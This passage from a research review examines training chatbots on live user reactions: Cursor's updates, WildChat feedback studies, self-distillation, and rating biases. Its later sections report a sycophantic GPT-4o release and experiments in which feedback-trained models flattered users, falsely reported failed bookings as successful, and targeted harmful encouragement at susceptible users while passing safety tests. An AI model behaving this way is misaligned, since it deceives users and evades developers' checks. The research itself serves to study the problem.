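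This doesn't show that users liked the needless goodbyes. They may have given the extra hearts for the cheerful tone, and might have given more without the goodbyes. Meta also trained on one batch of old reactions, so a second round, using reactions to the new replies, might have made needless goodbyes less common. Hearts would be a slow way to learn this, though, because users rarely give one even when a reply doesn't annoy them.

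Cursor's signals are better in this respect, because a programmer who deletes an edit or complains leaves evidence of a failure. Programmers also tend to notice broken code within the hour or so that Composer usually waits for a reaction. Live users are therefore most likely to expose cheating when it interferes with what they are trying to do and the training data records their objection. A friendly assistant's factual errors don't reliably interfere with users' tasks or lead to recorded objections.

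Longer tasks will make quick feedback harder to get, even for code. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours and users to give less frequent but clearer feedback. If a task takes a day and a new version of the model appears every five hours, the user will be judging a model that is four or five versions out of date.

### What other developers disclose

Most companies reveal much less than Cursor about how they use reactions. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and excludes business customers' data by default, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, an OpenAI help page updated in March 2026. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. The page doesn't explain how these ratings affect the model's weights or how soon. OpenAI has disclosed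 one use, an extra reward based on the ratings, which it partly blamed for an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

ChatGPT also sometimes shows two replies and asks which one the user prefers, saying the choice will help improve ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't described any immediate update from these choices. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the two replies were often practically identical or both wrong. The 2016 chatbot's designers had addressed both problems by offering more varied candidates and letting users write a reply themselves. Google runs similar votes in AI Studio, its site for developers, to learn which outputs people find most helpful. It could be using the votes for training or only to compare models.

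OpenAI's closest announced example of continuous learning applied to the choice of model, not the wording of replies. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons for longer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router as "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switch models and which responses they prefer. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

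Paid reviewers still make many of the judgements. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' ChatGPT prompts. A contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several generated replies, using written guides on what makes a reply excellent. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Because the contractors weren't part of the conversation, they have to guess what the user needed. The guides also bring back some of the hand-written criteria that human choices were supposed to replace.

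Companies may prefer reviewers partly because users' feedback is hard to collect. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined the feedback tools in 32 AI products, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Common problems were hard-to-find tools, unclear wording, and little benefit to users for taking part.

Developers of other coding tools measure success as Cursor does, but they don't necessarily train their models the same way. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that users accepted suggestions from its new Copilot model at a 12% higher rate. For a related model that suggests edits, however, GitHub used reinforcement learning with a grader it had designed, so the rewards didn't come directly from users' decisions. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's approach.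 It updates the model based on whether users accept or reject suggestions, then compares the new model with the old one in live use before release.

SpaceX bought Cursor and, in July 2026, released Grok 4.5, a model "trained alongside Cursor", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is unclear from that phrase whether the training used programmers' reactions. xAI, which developed earlier Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, has disclosed little about where its training data comes from. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored it 0 for explaining how it acquires training data, a criterion that covers data from its own products.

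Public information therefore isn't enough to determine how common live training is, since a company could be updating a chatbot every day from users' votes without disclosing it. Companies have publicly described fast updates for code and mostly slower, indirect ones for conversation.

### Should a released model keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many more systems should learn after release. They focus on what they call measurable deployment, where a system is too limited in size and computing power to reach the best possible behaviour but still receives a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. They argue that the best learner in this setting never stops learning, so a developer who freezes the weights gives up performance.

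They name four reasons why a frozen system falls behind:

- Its own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters what people like.
- The world changes for other reasons, such as seasons or new software libraries.
- The goals change, for example when a regulator introduces new rules.
- Situations come up that never occurred in training.

Developers usually respond by retraining periodically, so performance declines between updates and recovers after each one. A system that kept adjusting could avoid these declines. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. As friction builds up, a fixed policy eventually fails, while one that keeps learning continues to work.

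Real examples of systems that learn from live results include Cursor Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft's driver matching. Since 2021, Lyft has used reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers, updating its estimates as results come in. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes which matches are possible next. The system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened waits for passengers.

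Both examples show that learning after release can work at a large scale, but it is less clear whether that learning must be continuous. Cursor measured Tab's higher acceptance rate by comparing a new model with an older one. It hasn't reported what would happen if it froze the new model for a month, and it hasn't compared updates every five hours with weekly ones. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that faster updates may add little beyond some point.

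Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning, but they object that people decide when to do it, whereas the system could discover a good time for itself. Even Cursor's systems fall short of that standard, since engineers built the schedule and, with Composer, check each version before release. Those checks are understandable given the broken tool calls and needless questions.

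Safety is the most serious objection to live learning. Developers can test a fixed model for weeks and know that users will get the model they tested. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed model isn't safe either, because it degrades as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that a learning system could adapt to new safety rules. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show that the learning system would be safer. The gaps in a fixed chatbot's knowledge of recent news are fairly predictable, and a search tool can fill them without changing the weights. It is harder to anticipate a new habit that a model has learned from users since this morning, and a five-hour cycle leaves developers little time to look for one.

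Their argument also applies only where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted". Lyft can count completed rides, and Cursor can check whether an edit is still in the code. Meta had plenty of hearts to learn from, and they predicted users' later hearts well, but a policy trained on them became less helpful. The first reason on the list creates a further problem for conversation. If an assistant changes what people like and then learns from what they like, its rewards can rise without the assistant improving, much as in the lock-in that Wei and colleagues described. For a chatbot, the case for continual learning therefore depends more on finding a user reaction that can be trusted as a reward than on how quickly developers can update the weights.

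## Can the user's next message replace the choice?

Few users give a reply a heart or a thumbs-up, but anyone who continues a conversation has to write something. In that message they can explain what was wrong with the last reply, which they can't do by picking from a list. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often users do this in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had a language model sort the users' messages into five kinds.

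| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Retries with feedback outnumber praise by 21 to 1, and they make up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. Praise is rare partly because satisfied users often just leave.

The feedback category is broad. In one example, a user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes there saw it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it shows what the first answer could have covered. But the user may have been satisfied with that answer and wanted to know more, so 26.5% probably overstates how often people were dissatisfied.

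### Rewriting the reply

Jin and colleagues tried two ways of learning from these conversations. In the first, the model rewrites its reply based on the user's follow-up. They then label the rewrite as chosen and the original as rejected, and train the model on the pair with DPO. The training prompt also includes a profile of the user in up to five points, written by a language model from that person's earlier conversations.

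The second method covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, and a reward model scores them using the user's profile. The model is then trained with DPO on the best and worst replies. If someone's history suggests that they like statistics, replies with statistics should score higher.

In both methods, the user never sees the reply that the program labels as chosen. The rejected replies also differed from the ones users had objected to. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced its replies with ones from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, but kept the users' original complaints.

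OpenAI's o3 stood in for 100 WildChat users and compared the models' replies to new requests from those users with ChatGPT's original replies. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of comparisons, the version trained on rewrites won 52.0%, and the version trained on profile-based rankings won 51.3%. In a separate study, ten people preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 73% and 74% of the time, though they too were standing in for the original users.

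Much of the improvement didn't depend on users' complaints. A model trained on replies written without using the complaint or the earlier reply won 46.3% of the time, so the complaints account for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained. On AlpacaEval, which has no user history, they added only half a point.

The rewriting method also depended heavily on a reward model. It discarded every rewrite that scored below the original, along with other pairs that looked poor. The method gained 23.4 points with this filtering in one set of tests on users' requests, compared with 2.5 without it.

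Rewriting also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users were simulated. The researchers took 10,000 faulty maths solutions in which human annotators had already marked the mistakes. A simulated user then pointed out the first mistake in each solution, for example by saying that step 3 seemed to have an error. Real people who ask for help with maths can't usually locate the mistake so reliably.

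All of this training used fixed collections of conversations. Jin and colleagues expect "major gains" from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but left that to future work.

### Rereading the reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the rewrite and the reward model. Forward prediction in 2016 had to teach a model what a comment implied about its answer. Current language models can often work this out from the message, and the new method relies on that ability:

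1. The model writes a reply, $y$, to the conversation so far, $x$.
2. The user responds with a message, $o$.
3. The program adds $o$ to the original prompt, with a note telling the model to use this future message as guidance. It then calculates how probable each word of the original reply would have been.
4. Words that became more probable get a positive reward, and words that became less probable get a negative one. A policy gradient changes the weights accordingly.

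The reward for the word at position $i$ is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}$$

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but gives it 3% with the objection in its context. The comma's reward is $\log(0.03/0.60)$, or about −3.0. If the probability of "YES" rises from 70% to 90%, its reward is about 0.25. The update therefore discourages the extra words and slightly encourages the answer, whereas imitating a picked reply reinforces every word in it.

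On average, these updates move the model towards the answer it would have given if its input had included the user's response. This is called self-distillation because the same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher is given that response.

If the next message is unrelated to the reply, the two probabilities should be about equal and little should change. Kleine Buening and colleagues checked this with examples such as a user who asks for an email to a colleague and then for 27 times 4. The rewards for the words of the email were close to zero.

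They also give a mathematical argument that the method serves the user's hidden reward, $r$. It assumes that users' messages follow a simple formula and that the model adjusts its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. If a whole reply has probability $p_0$ before the model reads the user's message and $p_1$ afterwards, they derive this average over the possible messages:

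$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log (p_1 / p_0)\right] = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

The paper calls $Z$ a normalisation term, but it depends on the reply, so the reply with the highest reward needn't rank first. Bayes' rule also has the wrong effect in the water example. The objection is strong evidence that the model had been wordy, so applying the rule strictly would make "YES, water is wet" more probable. The method presumably works because the prompt presents the message as guidance for a better answer. The experiments are therefore a better reason to trust the method than the derivation is.

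### What 14,000 conversations taught

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 WildChat conversations from a set selected for signs of feedback. The conversations contained about 50,000 replies that a user had responded to. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written those replies, so the models being trained learned from reactions to other models' replies, and the update only approximated the one above. The table shows scores for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights.

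| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (hard maths and coding prompts) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The smaller model improved most at chat, but its score on hard prompts fell by 1.2 points, while the larger model's rose by 1.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can interpret users' responses reliably, and that smaller models are less able to do so. But there are only 500 hard prompts, so both changes could be chance. Two Olmo models with 7 billion parameters improved on most tests, usually by less than 2 points.

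Training the 4B model to imitate the logged replies halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those replies. The researchers don't report a test with users' messages swapped between conversations, which would show how much of the gain depends on what people wrote.

Training the 8B model on a random sample of WildChat instead of the selected conversations shrank its gain on AlpacaEval from 2.6 points to 1.4 and lowered its score on hard prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. The unselected messages did little harm, but the model improved less.

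### Adapting to one person, in simulation

The same method can run during a conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues had the 4B model write summaries for a user played by another language model, which commented on each summary. The user liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. After 50 interactions, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 they won over 95% of the time. The weights changed after every 16 interactions, so the first 50 included only about three updates. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model's summaries changed to match.

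An 8B model learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. This is encouraging because the 2016 chatbot's designers had worried that quick learning would erase older lessons. However, style rules are easier to retain together than hundreds of specific replies.

Simulated users make the task much easier. These were told to comment only on whether a reply suited their profile, and the judge used the same profile and ignored factual accuracy. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real feedback, using a language model to check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and detailed enough to act on. The feedback passed on 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real users. Matching the kinds of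 task hardly changed the gap.

Later systems have mostly kept the simulated users and improved other parts of the process. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a server that trains a model in the background while people use it. A judge model reads each reaction and scores the reply 1, 0 or −1. If the reaction contains a usable correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint for the teacher. Hints are available less often than scores but carry more information. With simulated users from different professions, the model adapted to each user's preferences in about ten sessions.

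Self-distillation doesn't leave a readable record of what the model has learned about someone. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a list of written guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. The program revises the list as evidence accumulates and includes it in the prompt during self-distillation. In tests with a simulated user's comments, adding the list raised one model's win rate over its untrained version from 84.5% to 88.9%, and another's from 89.0% to 90.3%. A third model's fell from 87.0% to 86.3%. The gains are modest, but a user could read the list and correct wrong guesses.

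A system can also adapt to its users without changing the model. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) store notes about each user's preferences and learn which notes to put in the prompt. The reward comes largely from keywords in the user's next message, so "redo" counts against the last turn and "thanks" counts in its favour. With simulated users, the method completed about as many tasks as a strong note-taking system and took the users less effort.

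The table compares the experiments that changed a model's weights.

| Experiment | Did the model learn during use? | Were the users real? | Did another model score the replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, WildChat | No | Yes | No |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, personal style | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, personal agents | Yes | No | Yes |
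| Hwang and colleagues, comments on style | Yes | No | No |

The experiments with real people used stored conversations, and the live experiments used simulated people, so it is still unknown how well a model would learn live from real users' messages.

### How noisy is conversational feedback?

A program that learns from users' messages may first have to identify which ones contain feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 108 conversations and asked GPT-4o-mini to sort the messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback. It sorted only 55% correctly. Self-distillation avoids this sorting step, but the model still has to interpret the message.

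Praise is rare, and it is also a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In logs from a site where people test chatbots, many of these requests came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it when it complied.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each request twice, once from scratch and once by revising the old reply in light of the complaint. A reward model scored the revision higher in only 19% of cases when given just the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint, still less than half.

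With WildChat data, a Mistral model trained on the revisions scored 6.32 on short questions, compared with 5.77 for one trained on the fresh answers. But on long, detailed requests, the model trained on revisions scored 31.8 and the other scored 51.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model less careful about following clear instructions.

Jin and colleagues found that revisions made better training data than fresh answers, so the two papers seem to conflict. One likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than most of the models whose replies it revised, so working from a weak reply may have made its answers worse. In the later experiment, Llama revised replies about as good as its own, and a reward model removed the bad revisions.

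Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) object more directly in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that the feedback is useful but that automatic judges fail to detect this. To test this, they planted errors in good answers, such as swapping cause and effect, and asked two models to improve the answers with and without a comment on the error. They repeated the comparison with real users' complaints.

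| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

For real complaints where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong AI judge preferred that version just 34% of the time with the larger model and 54% with the smaller one. The judge seemed to favor changes of style over the correction, and it had the most trouble with errors that a model couldn't fix on its own.

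The results on planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. The figures for real complaints are weaker evidence. A complaint counted as "fixed" if another AI judge thought the new reply addressed it, which favours a model that had read the complaint. That judge also agreed poorly with a human annotator, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues changed only individual replies. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but didn't test that.

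A correction can also apply only to the person who made it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a shared model shouldn't learn to make every pasta recipe vegan, though a personal copy perhaps should. A language model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as applying to every user who asked the same question.

Li and colleagues tried to build this distinction into training. Their system, SLIFT, splits each message into points and sorts them by whether any good answer would need them. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour. An optional extra, such as a request for a kitchen analogy, trains a second component that suggests changes only where they seem to fit. Unrelated requests change nothing. With real feedback and an 8B model, only 19% of the points were necessary corrections, while 43% were optional and 38% led to no change.

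In tests with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised that model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method reached only 49.6. Part of SLIFT's lead comes from revising some replies before sending them. Without that step, it scored 51.9.

### What a pick tells that a message doesn't

Choosing one of five replies conveys at most 2.3 bits of information, a little more than two yes-or-no answers. A next message such as "I said YES or NO only" can convey more because it identifies what was wrong with the reply and implies how to fix it. It also takes no extra effort from the user.

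But the next message doesn't compare replies. A user who picks from a list has seen both the chosen reply and the rejected ones, while a user who objects to "YES, water is wet" has seen only that reply, so the program has to infer a better one. Messages also give an uneven picture of what people think. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues started from had no follow-up, and the data don't show whether those users left satisfied or gave up.

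A program can record a choice correctly without understanding it. With self-distillation, the update depends on how the model interprets the user's message, so if the model misreads the message, it trains on that mistake. Even an accurate interpretation may not improve the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a student towards a better teacher doesn't guarantee that the student improves, because the two can differ in ways unrelated to quality.

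The teacher can also drift with the student. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), a model became increasingly confident when trained on answers it had produced with extra information. When the teacher's weights were gradually updated with the student's, the teacher became more confident too, and performance fell further than with a fixed teacher. The experiment used reasoning problems, not chat, but the same feedback loop could occur in a live system that always uses its latest weights as the teacher.

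Users' reactions can instead train a separate reward model. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion weights on these reactions, without any pairs of replies labelled by annotators. They matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion weights. But this approach requires a second model, which self-distillation was meant to avoid.

Conversations sometimes contain comparisons. When a user complains, a chatbot usually tries again, so the user sees two versions, and their next message may show whether the second was better. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses that message to update the model only on the second attempt. A program could also treat the message as a comparison of the two attempts, which would provide some of the same information as a pick from a list without showing users a list.

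## What goes wrong when user approval drives training?

Training a chatbot on its users' reactions pushes it towards replies they approve of, but it can learn to win approval without becoming more useful. Although developers don't have to write down what makes a reply good, they still have to decide how to ask users for approval and how to use it in training.

### What do developers still decide?

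People's choices contain information that written tests miss. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave programmers a free tool that suggested two pieces of code from different models, and recorded which one they accepted. They used 11,604 choices from 1,642 people to rank ten models. The ranking agreed much more closely with votes on coding questions at Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots (a correlation of 0.62), than with most standard coding tests (0.1 or less), though ten models is a small sample.

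In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar for chat. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated up to four replies to their opening message and continued with the model they liked best. The researchers trained new models on these ratings in one batch, then invited 530 of the same people back to compare the results. Of the traits they measured, specificity (concrete content that fitted the person instead of platitudes) best predicted a high rating. None of the hand-written chatbot rewards from 2016 or 2019 measured specificity.

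However, developers still choose whom to ask. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much replies in three collections of human choices agreed with the user. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena picked the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a collection of choices from annotators in five countries, annotators picked the less agreeable reply more often, by 2 points. The conversations also differed, so the choice of people may not explain the whole gap.

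Developers also decide what counts as approval. In *PRISM-X*, people's ratings and the prices they said they would pay gave the same favourite model 72% of the time. Their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote, only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A developer who rewards long conversations would therefore often favour a different model from one who rewards votes, even with the same users.

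When users disagree, training has to favour some people's choices over others'. Pooling everyone's choices favours the majority and the people who make the most choices. Updating the model after each choice can favour whoever used the chatbot last.

Returning to written criteria wouldn't remove these problems, because a rubric can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They wrote one rubric that emphasised each value and another that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

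### Order, length and speed

The way a program displays replies can change which one people pick. *Copilot Arena* showed programmers one suggestion above the other, and they accepted the upper one 86% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.8 in score gives the same advantage. Accepting the upper suggestion took one key and accepting the lower one took two, but people spent a median of six seconds before accepting the upper one, so they weren't just pressing the easier key by reflex. Those who accepted the lower one took nine seconds, and longer when the two suggestions were similar. They were probably comparing the suggestions, while many of those who accepted the upper one had probably settled for the first acceptable suggestion.

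Chi and colleagues put the two suggestions in random order, so neither model gained from its position on average. This works for a ranking based on thousands of votes, but each vote still contains little information. Suppose that people take the upper suggestion without comparing 72% of the time, and otherwise always take the better one. They would then choose the upper suggestion 86% of the time and the better one only 64% of the time. A chatbot that changes its weights after every pick would often learn from a reply's position.

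Another problem with the 2016 chatbot was that it listed its most probable reply first. If users favoured the top of the list, their picks would make that reply even more probable and keep it at the top. Listing the replies in random order would prevent this.

The size of position bias depends on the setting. In *PRISM-X*, people saw four models side by side and ranked the last one best 28.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a difference of only 5.1% between two positions among human annotators, and stronger models may have written more of the replies in the favoured position. But *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) describes a larger effect on a site that switched from listing equally rated answers by age to listing them in random order. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen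 when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer also grew with the number of answers, so the bias may be larger in chatbots that show five candidates to a busy user.

Simulated users can be much worse than real ones. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and hold the conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%.

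Showing replies in random order doesn't correct for the effect of length. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The model trained on everyone's pooled ratings wrote first replies about 49 characters longer than the original model's. At that rate, the extra length alone would raise its odds by 25%, and its actual advantage was 31%. Developers can limit the length of replies or adjust for it statistically, but both require them to decide how much length should count, because longer replies are sometimes better for having more useful information.

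*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, lists confidence, emojis and speed among other possible influences on votes, and notes that some people may vote without reading both replies carefully. Chi and colleagues prevented speed from influencing votes by waiting for both suggestions before showing either. But the longer people waited, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion. The researchers partly offset this by pairing faster models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

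### When approval and benefit diverge

People can approve of replies that are bad for them, even when they choose from a well-designed list. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

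According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

A small change in how rewards are combined can cause this. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on the predicted thumbs rating. If the thumbs rating makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.06 higher overall. If it makes up 30%, the flattering reply scores 0.01 higher, and training starts to favor flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unclear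 how much they contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release also failed to catch the sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users liked the model. The trial measured user approval, which training had also rewarded, so it was a poor way to find out whether approval had become misleading.

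OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early.

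In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, let users choose between personalities, and explore ways to collect broader, democratic feedback. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide to whether users benefit than an immediate thumbs-up, but it takes longer to measure, so it would be hard to use for fast updates.

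*PRISM-X* provides more controlled evidence that training on people's choices can increase sycophancy. On a 10-point scale, as graded by a language model, training raised sycophancy by 0.50, attempts to build a relationship with the user by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. People gave higher ratings when each trait was stronger. Multiplying each increase by the strength of its association with ratings gives about 2.2 extra points out of 100 for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. By this rough calculation, ratings rose most because of greater specificity, which is useful, but sycophancy raised them too.

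Flattery can also build up within a conversation. When a model was more sycophantic in one turn, the person tended to be slightly more agreeable in the next, and when the person was more agreeable, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic. With simulated users, more agreeable messages were instead followed by less sycophantic replies, so a simulation could miss this feedback loop.

Other evidence suggests that people's choices are not the main source of sycophancy. In the three collections studied by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the more agreeable reply was preferred only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

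Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 percentage points in four of nine comparisons, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one.

These findings are compatible with the GPT-4o episode, since rewarding a model based on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differs from preference training for an open model. Together they suggest that approval can strengthen a tendency that comes mostly from earlier training. If so, a live chatbot offers flattering replies from the start. When all five replies flatter the user, choosing one can't teach the model to be frank, so the user would have to write a different reply.

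Expert users don't fully solve the problem. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 5% for the third most preferred. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so this comparison is weak evidence.

Length, clarity and completeness explained clinicians' choices between answers slightly better than the clinicians' own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness are merits, but someone who values them can still overlook a dangerous error. To correct for this, Elhassan and colleagues reverse a choice when the same clinician rated the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness. Two written criteria can therefore take precedence over the clinician's overall judgement.

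### Different behaviour for susceptible users

A model can also learn to behave badly only with the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, which is like DPO but learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of pairs. After each round of training, the updated model produced the replies for the next.

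The model learned different harmful habits in different settings. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful and liked being encouraged. When a booking tool failed, the model told users their booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had already been trained for safety.

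At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by reducing the share of susceptible users to 2%. The model still learned to give those users harmful encouragement, while treating almost everyone else appropriately.

Training on user approval can teach a model to give susceptible users harmful encouragement even if they make up only 2% of users. Suppose these users approve only of harmful encouragement and everyone else approves only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice wins approval from 98% of users. A model that can tell the two groups apart can win approval from 100%, so training continues to reward it for finding clues about who is susceptible. The result held even when the users' background information didn't describe them as gullible.

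Live feedback gives a model more clues about the person judging its replies than paid annotation does. Someone who chats with the model and then votes has already revealed something about their beliefs, mood and circumstances, while the model usually has no information about a paid annotator who judges a stored reply.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in standard safety data, which didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather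 at their destination. This is harder to detect than a lie, which the user would eventually discover.

Filtering could fail even when the filter recognised most harmful replies, because borderline cases still got through and the model learned from them to produce clearly harmful replies. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the targeted behaviour when 2% of users were susceptible, as the trained model scored no differently from the original.

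The model's private reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. In it, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though it often also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the conversations used in training, because general tests may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Only a developer with access to those conversations can do this.

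The main limitation is that the researchers told the simulated users what to approve of. The experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it or how easily a model would recognise those people. The calculation still applies to real users as long as some of them reward harmful replies and the model can tell who they are.

### Hostile users

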